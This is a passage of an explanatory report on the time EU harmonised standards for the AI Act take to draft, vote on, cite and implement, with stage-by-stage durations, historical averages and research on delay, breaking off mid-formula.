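# How long AI safety standards take to write, adopt and comply with under binding law

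## Why a binding AI law depends on technical standards

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out how to do or test something. Firms do not have to follow a standard unless a law makes it binding. Toys, lifts and medical devices have had European standards for decades, and a European committee has been writing standards for artificial intelligence since 2021.

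The main law behind that work is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include those for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and those that form part of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law. Depending on the system, the provider does this itself or uses a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to do it.

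The Act describes these duties broadly and leaves the technical detail to standards. The duties bind firms from a fixed day, the date of application, which can fall years after the law enters into force. Committees write the standards by consensus, and their finishing date is much harder to set in advance. Whether a legal deadline is workable therefore depends on how long the standards take to write and gain legal effect, and how long firms then need to implement them.

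### How EU law divides the work

The EU has made product law this way since 1985, when, according to the European Ombudsman, the "New Approach" confined legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), explains that an essential requirement names a result to attain or a hazard to deal with, but does not specify the technical solution. The law needs no regular rewriting as technology changes, because authorities judge a product by the state of technical knowledge on the day it goes on the market. In the AI Act, the essential requirements are Articles 9 to 15, according to the Commission's order for the standards. They cover risk management, data, documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness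 and cybersecurity.

An order of that kind is called a standardisation request. It is a formal list of standards, with a deadline, that the Commission sends to the European standards bodies. A European standard they write in response, in support of an EU law, is called a harmonised standard. For the AI Act, the Commission sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission lists ten areas that the request covers in its questions and answers on the subject. Eight correspond to the requirements just named, and the other two are quality management and conformity assessment.

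A finished harmonised standard has no special legal effect until it is cited, meaning that its reference is published in the Official Journal of the EU. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The Commission says this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority with doubts about the system has to disprove conformity.

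The words "to the extent" limit what a firm can rely on when planning for a deadline. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the law, and a firm gains the presumption only for the mapped requirements whose clauses it has applied. An international standard does not carry the presumption unless the Commission has cited a European version of it. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission ordered a new standard. A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 may have a head start on the work, but it does not gain the presumption by doing so.

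### What Article 9 leaves undecided

Article 9, on risk management, shows how much remains for a standard to settle. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must run a continuous process throughout the system's life:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in foreseeable misuse;
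- evaluate further risks that come to light from monitoring after the sale;
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

The provider must design risks out as far as technically feasible and mitigate those it cannot eliminate. It must ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Before sale, it must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

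Article 9 does not define "acceptable" or specify the metrics and thresholds. Suppose a firm sells software for ranking job applicants and finds that it ranks applicants over fifty below younger people with similar records. Before the firm tests a corrected version, it has to choose a metric. It could compare how often each group reaches the shortlist, or how often the software wrongly rejects qualified people from each group, and these measures can give different results. The firm then needs a threshold, perhaps a gap of two or five percentage points, and enough test cases to be confident that the true gap is below it. Finally, somebody must decide whether the remaining gap is acceptable, and the article does not specify whose judgment counts. Two careful firms could make different choices at each step and both believe they had complied.

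While the law was still under negotiation, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's approach to acceptability unworkable and argued for amendments that would add reasonableness, cost–benefit considerations and guidance from regulators. The proposal had required that "any" residual risk be acceptable. The final text refers to the "relevant" residual risk and limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, but it still contains no test of acceptability.

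Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Vagueness* that Article 15's robustness provisions also set general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. Their examples suggest why a legislature would hesitate to write numbers into the law, since no single error rate would suit both a filter that selects videos for children and a shoplifter detector. The filter should exclude some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while the detector's operator may accept many false alarms in order to catch most thieves.

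The same researchers doubt that the planned standards will fill the gap, because they are meant to apply across all sectors and do not yet include detail for particular uses. If the researchers are right, a firm could still have to make several of its hardest choices itself, even if a standard is ready on time.

### Why a voluntary standard still affects the deadline

Providers can follow a harmonised standard, but they "are free to choose another technical solution", according to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page. A manufacturer that does so must demonstrate by other means that its product meets the essential requirements, according to the Blue Guide. The firm with the ranking software would have to write down why it chose its metric, why a five-point gap is acceptable and why its test set is large enough, then defend that reasoning to an authority that might disagree.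 If a cited standard settled those points, the firm would show that it had followed the relevant clauses, and the authority would have to prove that the system still fell short.

A missing standard can also mean that some manufacturers need an outside body to assess their products. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. For products containing high-risk AI, Article 43 of the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a gap on a single requirement rules out self-assessment. The article's current wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

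Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts when suitable harmonised standards are missing. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, they give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are somewhat less voluntary than standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

There is a reasonable case that missing standards should not delay a legal deadline, because the duty comes from the law. The Blue Guide says harmonised standards "never replace legally binding essential requirements", and that those requirements are meant to be worded so that authorities can assess conformity even where no harmonised standard exists. A firm that has every standard must still carry out its own risk assessment. On this view, a provider could have started on Article 9 as soon as the Act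 was published, by listing risks, collecting test data and documenting its choices, and a provider that waited for a standard did so at its own risk. Tying the duty to the standard would also let the drafting committee control when the law begins to bind. Businesses sit on that committee alongside researchers, consumers and NGOs, as its secretariat told national officials in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

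EU lawmakers gave late standards as a reason when they postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. In the preamble to the amending regulation, they warned that implementation costs would rise significantly. They also cited late guidance and the late establishment of national authorities, so the postponement is weak evidence about standards alone, and it does not prove that firms could not have complied. The preamble also raises the problem that, without shared technical instruments, authorities in different member states may interpret the same requirement differently. A provider's careful reasoning may then satisfy one authority but not another. Compliance without standards therefore seems possible, but at a higher cost and with less certainty about the result. That is reason enough to consider when standards will arrive before setting a compliance date, though it does not excuse a firm that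 has done nothing in the meantime.

### Three periods and the margin

The time between the Commission's request and a compliant product divides into three periods.

**Drafting** runs from the standardisation request until CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. It includes the public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies comment and vote on a full draft, and usually the formal vote, in which they approve or reject the final text.

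The Commission then checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it. The Blue Guide stresses that citation is not automatic, since the Commission may refuse to cite a standard or may cite it with restrictions.

During **implementation**, the provider compares its practice with the standard, changes the system where necessary, tests it, completes the documentation and goes through conformity assessment. Implementation time is the number of months from a usable standard to a compliant product.

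The margin is what remains before the law binds:

margin = date of application − (citation date + implementation time)

Suppose a law applies from 1 January 2030 and firms need 12 months to implement a standard. If the Commission cites the standard on 1 July 2028, firms are ready on 1 July 2029, with a margin of six months. If citation slips by ten months, to 1 May 2029, firms are not ready until 1 May 2030. The margin is then −4 months, and a firm that relied on the standard would miss the deadline. The formula has no separate term for drafting time because the citation date already reflects it.

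A provider usually needs several standards, so its margin depends on the one it finishes implementing last. It can increase that margin by starting work from a draft, or from the published text before citation, so that the periods overlap. It may then have to redo work if the text changes or the Commission restricts the citation.

### The dates that now apply

The 2026 amendment moved back both dates on which the high-risk duties start to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, also to apply by 2 August 2028.

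Neither date applies to every system at once. If a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant cut-off, it may generally keep selling units of that model without new obligations until the design changes significantly. The margin therefore matters most for new systems and for products that their makers revise often, which probably include much AI software.

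Some of the standards had already missed their deadlines when the legislature chose these dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, was published that month and that the rest were still in development.

General-purpose AI models are large models that can serve many different uses, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. The formula cannot be applied to them because there is no citation date to use. Article 40 offers their providers a presumption of conformity too, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's note. The Commission points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives practical guidance but no presumption of conformity. The Act's chapter on these models has applied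 since 2 August 2025.

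## From request to legal effect, stage by stage

A European committee can write a standard from scratch or start with a text from ISO and IEC, the two main worldwide standards bodies. Either way, the standard goes through successive drafts and ballots, and a harmonised standard must also satisfy the Commission before it has legal effect. The rules set fixed times for most ballots and administrative tasks, but largely leave open how long the writing takes.

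### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC jointly write AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Their members are national standards bodies, and a body that commits to a committee's work is a participating member of that committee. The table follows the common rules in ISO/IEC (2026), which replaced several older sets on 5 October 2026. Rossi (2026) told ISO's committees about this change in May, in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*.

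| Stage and who acts | Length | Needed to pass | What sends it back | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal: participating members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides | Two-thirds in favour, and four or five members that name experts | Too few votes or too few experts | Members approve but offer no experts |
| Working draft: experts in a working group | No fixed length | Consensus in the group | Disagreement among the experts | A wish to widen the scope, which needs a two-thirds vote |
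| Committee draft: members comment | 8 weeks, up to 16 | Consensus, as the chair judges it; in doubt, two-thirds | Unresolved comments | A second committee draft |
| Enquiry draft: all national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | A failed vote | A revised enquiry draft instead of a final one |
| Final draft: all national bodies vote | 6 weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft | A failed vote | Negative votes with technical reasons |
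| Publication: central office | 6 weeks | No vote | | |

Abstentions and negative votes without reasons do not count in these ballots. At the enquiry and the final ballot, the limit on negative votes is often harder to meet than the two-thirds requirement. For example, if only participating members vote, with 18 in favour and 7 against, the draft has 72% support but fails because 28% of the votes are negative.

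Before the enquiry, a draft advances by consensus, which does not require unanimity. A member with a sustained objection has a right to a hearing and an appeal, but no veto. The chair can therefore advance the draft despite the objection, though the same objection may lead to a negative vote at the enquiry. A draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes goes directly to publication. If the committee accepts technical changes, it must send the text to a final ballot or hold another enquiry vote, lasting eight weeks.

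Once a project is on the committee's programme, members spend 26 weeks (8 + 12 + 6) commenting and voting if each step happens once. The schedule allows another 48 weeks for the office work in between: 4 to compile comments on the committee draft, 16 to submit the enquiry draft, 16 to prepare the final text and 12 to send it out for the last ballot.

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that does not reach the enquiry stage within 30 months or the final ballot within 36. A committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months, and time spent on testing between laboratories does not count towards these limits. Projects that already had an extension were automatically moved to a limit of 36 months plus 12, according to Japan's national standards organisations (JISC/JSA, 2026).

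ISO committees have also planned their work by choosing a standard development track, which sets a target number of months for the whole project. An older ISO planner had tracks of 24, 36 and 48 months, with 36 as the default. ISO's project management guide gives an example schedule for an 18-month track. The project starts on 15 June 2017, the committee submits the enquiry draft by 15 February 2018, the enquiry closes on 15 July, and ISO publishes the standard on 15 December 2018. That schedule has no final ballot, so under the present rules it would work only if the enquiry led to no technical changes. Several joint ISO/IEC projects that ISO (2026) listed as new in February 2026 were on the 36-month track.

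### The Commission's request and the work item

In Europe, the process for a harmonised standard starts when the Commission drafts a standardisation request and consults on it. At this stage, CEN and CENELEC set up an ad hoc group to look for obstacles such as unrealistic deadlines or missing resources, according to CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a training course for committee staff. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all the committees, then vote on whether to accept the request. They cannot make acceptance conditional on funding or a later change of deadline, and if they accept, they commit to delivering on time. National bodies that think a deadline is impossible therefore have to object before the vote.

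Changing a request after it has been issued is slow. CEN and CENELEC may merge or split the standards it lists if they justify doing so, but they cannot add any. CEN-CENELEC (2021) told drafters that an extra standard or a later deadline requires a new request from the Commission, which takes several months. A request also has an expiry date, after which CEN and CENELEC have no legal basis for offering the standards to the Commission.

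Funding can cause further delay. The EU agency that pays for standards work invites proposals every March, July and October, and applicants must then prepare a grant agreement. CEN-CENELEC's training course advises negotiators to allow for this time when discussing the request's deadlines.

Each standard on the list becomes a work item, an entry in a committee's programme with its own target dates. At least five national members must commit to taking part, so a shortage of volunteers is an early warning sign. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, the vote on a new work item lasts four weeks, or up to eight if the committee's leaders decide so beforehand. This and the paper's other changes take effect in two batches, in the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

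The votes on the request, the work item, the enquiry draft and the final draft all use the same thresholds, which CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) set out:

- In CEN, at least 55% of the votes must be in favour, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.
- In CENELEC, a simple majority of members must be in favour, with at least 71% of the weighted votes.

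A few populous countries can therefore block a CEN draft that most members support. For standards that the Commission has requested, the two organisations count the votes twice, once for all members and once for a class they call "blue-type" members. If the results differ and discussion does not settle the matter, the blue-type members' view prevails. The two organisations introduced separate rules for requested standards to comply with a 2022 EU regulation, according to CEN's *Voting policy*.

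Adoption of the work item also starts a standstill, during which national bodies may not publish new national standards on the subject without permission. The technical board has up to five months to decide on a request for an exception. A country that expects the European standard to be late therefore needs an exception before it can publish its own.

### Drafting and the public enquiry

A working group of experts writes the text, under a parent committee such as JTC 21. No rule fixes how long this takes. The work item has target dates for the enquiry and the formal vote, and the committee's leaders can change them once without a formal decision, according to CEN's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage*. The committee can also vote to give itself a tolerance of 39 weeks. These date changes are usually the first sign of trouble that outsiders can see. If a committee has used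 both options and then delivers the final draft more than four weeks late, CEN cancels the work item, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*.

The draft goes to public enquiry when the chair judges that the committee has reached consensus. If there is doubt, the committee can decide by majority. The central office of CEN and CENELEC edits the draft within five weeks, national bodies have four weeks to prepare their consultations, and a 12-week vote follows, for a total of 21 weeks. The total was 25 weeks in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026), because an eight-week translation into French and German came before the vote. The translation now overlaps with the vote. A national body can still ask for four more weeks, but only before the vote opens.

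The committee must decide on every comment from the enquiry, including those from countries that voted in favour, so a draft can pass comfortably and still need a lot of work. If the draft fails, or if the committee has rewritten much of it, the committee may hold a second enquiry of the same length, but not a third. If there is still no consensus, it must abandon the work or publish a lesser document, such as a technical specification, which is not a European standard and so cannot become a harmonised one.

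### Comments, formal vote and publication

Resolving the comments has no fixed length either, apart from the target date for the final draft. From early 2027, the committee will have six weeks after a positive enquiry to tell the central office how it will proceed. If it has accepted no technical changes, the standard will normally be published without a formal vote. Committees could already skip the vote in such cases, but they had to take a decision to do so. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC also adopted special shortcuts for the delayed AI Act standards.

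The new default gives committees a reason to refuse improvements. If a national body points out during the enquiry that a test method is weak, the committee can correct it and face a formal vote, or publish the text unchanged and leave the correction for a later revision. A committee pressed by a legal deadline may well publish without the correction.

For a formal vote, the central office takes five weeks to edit the final draft and members then have four weeks to vote, with no extensions. In May 2026 this process took 18 weeks, including five for translation and eight for the ballot. After the vote, the committee can make technical changes only in rare cases, to prevent a defective standard, and only with the technical board's approval. If the vote fails, the committee can try a second vote, transfer the work to ISO, turn the text into another type of document or drop it.

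Publication takes about 11 more weeks, according to CEN: five for the central office to prepare the final text, two for the committee's secretary to check it and four for translation. The check takes two weeks longer in December and from mid-June to mid-August. National bodies then announce the standard within three months, and normally within six they adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. Citation does not have to wait for these national steps. Since 2025, CEN and CENELEC have offered each standard to the Commission as soon as they publish it, instead of in quarterly batches, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*.

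### The Commission's consultants and Annex Z

A harmonised standard goes through additional checks during drafting. The Commission, through a contractor, hires independent experts to assess whether the draft fits the law and the request. CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* describes three assessments: one of the "mature draft" that is technically ready for the enquiry, one of the draft during the enquiry, and one of the final text before the formal vote. Each normally takes 35 calendar days, but it can take longer in August and December, and the count stops if documents are missing.

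Before the consultants assess the mature draft and the final text, the central office does its own quality check within 15 working days, and the committee then has four weeks to respond. A complete round therefore takes about 12 weeks (three for the check, four for the response and five for the assessment). The consultants may explain their comments at a meeting, but they may not help write the standard.

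A finding of "lack of compliance" does not delay the ballot during the enquiry, but just before the formal vote it suspends the vote. The committee can challenge the finding, and the contractor has 21 days to answer. If the committee solves the problem within seven weeks, the vote can go ahead. Otherwise it must submit the revised text for another 35-day assessment, and if that also fails, the technical board may have to choose between abandoning the project and removing the standard's link to the law. If the board removes the link, CEN or CENELEC can still publish the document as a European standard, but firms that follow it gain no presumption of conformity. A planner should therefore check that a newly published standard still has its legal annex.

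Drafters use the name Annex Z (ZA in CEN and ZZ in CENELEC) for the table that maps a standard's clauses to the law. For the AI Act, one row might pair the duty to test against metrics set in advance with the sub-clause on how to choose those metrics. The standard need not cover every requirement in the law, but the table must accurately show which ones it covers and should cite specific sub-clauses instead of whole chapters.

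CEN-CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), a course for committee staff, lists four main reasons for negative assessments between January 2024 and November 2025. Two concern the table in Annex Z, which either did not relate the law to the right clauses or was not detailed enough. The other two were tests that could not show compliance in a reproducible and objective way, and wording that left "room for arbitrary choices". The course's example of a clear requirement is that a slicing machine's noise must not exceed 70 decibels, which anyone with a sound meter can check.

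AI committees cannot easily write requirements of this kind. If the law does not define an acceptable risk, a committee can propose a threshold that will suit some uses badly, or let each provider choose its own and risk a negative assessment for doing so. The legislature is partly responsible for this difficulty. The European Union (2012) had already stated in the preamble to its regulation on standardisation that essential requirements "should be precisely defined" so that the standards bodies would not misinterpret them. According to the European Commission, its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and can point out such problems early, but they do not take part in the drafting.

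### Taking over an international standard

CEN and CENELEC must consider whether suitable international work exists before they write something new. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC, they can adopt a published international standard or develop one in parallel. In parallel development, ISO or IEC leads the drafting and the European members vote alongside. If the text already fits the law, the European committee can skip most of the drafting and mainly has to add Annex Z and check the references to other standards.

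If the text does not fit, its international origin makes it harder to change. The Commission's consultants send their comments to the European committee, but the international working group controls the text. According to CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU*, the European secretary passes the comments to the European experts in the IEC group and invites them to take the comments into account. Those experts then have to persuade colleagues from countries where EU law does not apply. The European committee can instead write its own modifications, but this loses some of the time saved. CEN and CENELEC now require an assessment as early as the committee draft, when the international group can still change the text fairly easily.

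CEN-CENELEC's figures for 2024 suggest that this problem is common. Harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC work took considerably longer to draft than those that began in Europe, but for standards with no link to EU law, the difference was small. This does not prove that legal fit causes the delay, since harmonised standards may cover harder subjects. CEN and CENELEC also published the comparison while arguing that the Commission's procedures account for much of the time. Still, both the figures and the case of ISO/IEC 42001 are reasons not to assume that starting from an existing ISO standard will save time.

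### Citation and the *James Elliott* ruling

After publication, the Commission reviews the standard itself and does not have to agree with its consultants. If it approves the standard, it adopts an implementing decision, a legal act that places the standard's reference in the Official Journal. It can also restrict the citation with a notice that particular clauses or uses do not give a presumption of conformity, as it did in 2025 with the EN 18031 cybersecurity standards for radio equipment. Fixing a standard after a restriction or refusal is slow because an amendment goes through the same enquiry and voting periods as a new standard.

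Lawyers and industry groups often trace the strictness of these checks to an October 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14). A builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked when pyrite in the stone swelled. The dispute partly concerned a European harmonised standard for such stone. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, given that a private body had written it. The Court of Justice held that it could, reasoning that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law because the Commission initiates and monitors its drafting and its legal effects depend on citation.

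On this reasoning, the Commission adds to EU law each time it cites a standard, and judges may have to interpret wording that engineers left loose on purpose. If a cited standard refers to "the latest version" of another standard, the committee responsible for that second standard could change the law by revising it, without any decision by a public authority. This helps to explain why the checks require dated references and clauses that leave little to interpretation. In December 2018 the Commission also began to cite standards through implementing decisions instead of simple communications.

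It is less clear how much the ruling slowed the process. The Commission already had a duty to assess standards under Article 10(5) of the 2012 regulation, adopted four years before the judgment. CEN-CENELEC reported in 2026 that the whole process, from request to citation, was significantly shorter than before that regulation. The ruling probably made the Commission less willing to overlook defects in standards.

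### The shortest path in months

The table adds up the prescribed periods for a standard that begins in Europe and meets no setbacks. It uses the rules that will be in force from early 2027 and assumes that the committee needs only one round of assessment before each ballot.

| Step | Without a formal vote | With a formal vote |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the work item | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Mature draft: quality check, revision, assessment (3 + 4 + 5) | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
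| Enquiry: editing, national preparation, vote (5 + 4 + 12) | 21 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Decision on the next step | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Final draft: quality check, revision, assessment (3 + 4 + 5) | none | 12 weeks |
| Formal vote: editing, ballot (5 + 4) | none | 9 weeks |
| Final text, checking, translation (5 + 2 + 4) | 11 weeks | 11 weeks |
| **Total** | **54 weeks (12.5 months)** | **75 weeks (17.3 months)** |

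A single technical change after the enquiry therefore adds at least 21 weeks, or nearly five months. Under the enquiry and voting periods that applied in May 2026, the route with a formal vote would take 13 weeks longer, for a total of 88 weeks (20.3 months). Some of the figures are maximums, and a quick committee could save a few weeks on its revisions, but the ballots cannot be shortened. From early 2027, a working group may also start drafting while the vote on the work item is still running.

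Both totals exclude the time needed to write the standard and the Commission's review, which follows publication. They are well below the roughly three years that CEN-CENELEC reported as the average drafting time for homegrown harmonised standards in 2024. A lawmaker who allows 18 months between request and citation leaves almost no time for the technical work, even if every vote succeeds.

Different bodies control the periods that have no firm limit. The Commission decides how long to spend preparing the request. The working group controls the drafting, within target dates that it can move, and the committee controls the handling of comments. The time taken by repeated assessments depends on both the committee and the consultants. Each failure before the formal vote can add about 12 weeks: seven for the committee to rewrite the text and five for the consultants to read it again. The Commission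 alone controls the review that leads to citation. The 2012 regulation requires it to publish the reference of a satisfactory standard "without delay", but doesn't set a number of days.

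## How long standards have taken in practice

On average, finished standards have taken much longer than the 12.5 to 17.3 months that Europe's fixed stages add up to. Published averages range from about two years to more than six, partly because organisations measure between different start and end points. Counting from a committee's first draft leaves out the time spent preparing a request or approving the project, and counting only to publication leaves out the wait for citation.

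### ISO's average

The standards that ISO published in 2002 took an average of 3.6 years to develop, according to *TMB Communiqué No. 19* (2003), a memo from the board that manages ISO's technical work. ISO presented this as an improvement and attributed it partly to projects that started with more mature documents, so the average excludes some of the time spent writing.

ISO also acknowledged that it had cancelled some overdue projects that then re-entered the programme at a later stage of development, which could make their development times look shorter than they were. At the time, ISO cancelled projects that were not published within seven years. Suppose a project was cancelled at that point, re-entered at the enquiry stage and published 18 months later. If ISO's database counted only the second attempt, it would show a development time of 1.5 years instead of at least 8.5. The memo does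 not give the number of such cases, so the size of the error is unknown.

ISO's goal was 36 months. Ernst-Peter Ziethen of DIN, the German standards body, who chaired the task force on the subject, blamed much of the delay on weak project management by committee secretariats. He also said that working groups did little between meetings and that committees had taken on more projects than their resources allowed. From September 2003, ISO cancelled projects that had gone five years without publication or two years (previously three) without movement. Stricter limits like these can lower the recorded average even if committees work no faster, because they remove slow projects from the count.

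Newer figures for international standards are less direct. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that traditional procedures "often" take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. That range is close to ISO's targets for most new projects, so it may reflect planned times more than actual ones. CEN-CENELEC measured an average of 2.66 years (32 months) in 2024 for European standards that drew on ISO or IEC work and had no link to EU law. This average covers only the international work that Europe took up.

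### The first international AI standards

*SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2020) lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the areas where SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, had recently started projects. According to the project record (ISO/IEC, 2023), the standard was due on 26 August 2023 and was published on 18 December 2023, 114 days late. If the project began by the end of 2020, it took at least 35 months. A start on 26 August 2020 would fit both the business plan and a 36-month track, and would make the total 39.7 months, or 3.3 years.

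ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, appears in the same business plan. It came out on 20 December 2023 (AI Standards Hub, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*, 2023), so it also took at least 35 months. Its AI-specific content draws partly on the committee's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which came out only 17 months earlier, on 19 July 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2022). A new committee may have to settle its basic terms while writing the standards that use them.

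The last part of the process took 40 to 50 weeks for two standards. British experts could comment on the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 42001 until 2 January 2023 (AI Standards Hub, 2022), and the standard came out 350 days (50 weeks) later. The enquiry vote on ISO/IEC 8183, an 11-page standard on the data life cycle, closed on 18 October 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2022). That standard came out 281 days (40 weeks) later, on 26 July 2023 (AI Standards Hub, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data life cycle framework*, 2023).

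ISO and IEC's current rules allow 40 weeks for these steps when there is a final ballot (16 + 12 + 6 + 6). The short standard took 40 weeks, and ISO/IEC 42001 took 50. These two cases suggest, but don't establish, that planners can predict the time needed after an enquiry better than the time needed for the writing before it. The ISO/IEC 42001 project took at least two years to reach the end of the British comment period.

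Adopting a finished text is much faster than writing a new one. CEN and CENELEC sent the European version of ISO/IEC 42001 to public enquiry on 20 November 2025, when their record for *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* still showed a planned publication date of 11 January 2028. Slovenia's national standards body, SIST (2026), published its edition on 7 May 2026, 5.5 months after the enquiry began but more than 28 months after ISO and IEC published the original.

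These standards all describe vocabulary, processes or ways of organising work, and none has to define when a particular AI system is safe enough to sell. Standards that do will probably take longer to agree. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore shows that an AI standard can be completed in three years, but it is weaker evidence of how long one typically takes.

### The European record

The Commission's evaluation of the 2012 regulation on standardisation covers the whole process by which a standard gains legal effect. The table gives the averages from the Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), a set of slides for national officials.

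| Phase | Before the 2012 regulation | Evaluated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares and adopts the request | 0.8 to 1 year | 1.7 years |
| European standards bodies accept it | 0.4 years | 0.1 years |
| Drafting | 2.9 to 5 years | 3.1 years |
| Standards bodies offer the finished standard to the Commission | 5.4 years | 0.3 years |
| Commission cites the standard | Not available | 0.9 years |
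| **Total** | **9.5 to 11.8 years** | **6.1 years** |

The total fell by at least 3.4 years, but drafting may not have become faster, since the new drafting time of 3.1 years is within the old range. The time between finishing a standard and offering it to the Commission fell by 5.1 years, while preparing the request took 0.7 to 0.9 years longer than before. The slides give no sample sizes or spread, so readers cannot tell from them how often a standard takes far longer than average, such as twice as long.

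Drafting times also depend on the kind of standard. According to CEN-CENELEC, harmonised standards that began in Europe took 3.06 years to draft in 2024, and those based on ISO or IEC work took 4.44 years. Standards without a link to EU law took 2.58 and 2.66 years respectively. A harmonised standard therefore took about 6 months longer than one without that link if it began in Europe, and about 21 months longer if it was based on ISO or IEC work.

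In March 2026, participants in a discussion between a European Parliament committee and the Commission cited an average of eight years, which CEN-CENELEC disputes. If drafting takes 4.4 years, as it does for a standard based on ISO or IEC work, rather than the 3.1 years in the table, the total is 7.4 years. Eight years is therefore too high as an average, but an individual standard could easily take that long.

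The last two phases have since become shorter. The end of quarterly batches should remove the 0.3-year wait before submission, and CEN and CENELEC report that the Commission's citation time fell to 0.7 years in 2026. A standard that began in Europe would now take 5.6 years (1.7 + 0.1 + 3.1 + 0.7). This estimate is rough because it combines drafting times from 2024 with citation times from 2026.

Some standards have waited much longer than average for citation. In December 2021, the European Commission still had to decide on two standards submitted in 2018 and five submitted in 2019, according to its *REFIT Scoreboard*. The two oldest had waited at least 35 months. The Commission described these seven standards as the remainder of a backlog that it had reduced.

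The European Commission only partly shares CEN-CENELEC's view that the extra checks on harmonised standards cause the delay. In its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), it accepts that procedures have become more burdensome, but also blames recurring quality problems in the drafts. It adds that CEN, CENELEC and a third body, ETSI, may have little incentive to work faster because the law lets the Commission send requests only to them.

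These explanations overlap, since a weak draft leads to another round of checks. They also rest partly on the opinions of people involved. The supporting research, *Evaluation study of the regulation (EU) 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (Bianchini and Gori, 2025), relied on documents, surveys, interviews, a public consultation and a workshop. None of these can separate the effect of the checks from the effect of a difficult subject.

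### Commercial conflict and delay

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) comes closer to isolating one cause of delay. It links a slowdown at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain from its decisions. The IETF writes many of the rules computers use to exchange data. Its early members were mainly academic and government researchers, but the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. Microsoft and AOL, for example, sent rival proposals to its instant messaging group while competing for that market.

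Simcoe (2010, manuscript version) collected 3,521 drafts that Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working groups received between January 1993 and December 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. He followed them until June 2008 and counted the days from the first version to the last. Standards took an average of 774 days, or 2.1 years, and the average rose by 49 days with each later year of submission.

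Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technology. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the IETF also publishes. The same groups write these documents, which go through the same review, but the IETF does not endorse them and nobody has to comply with them, so firms have little reason to argue over them. These documents took 595 days on average.

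He measured commercial interest by the share of company addresses on each group's mailing list in the year before a draft arrived, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. In simplified form, his model was:

T = αS + βD + τ(S × D) + other factors

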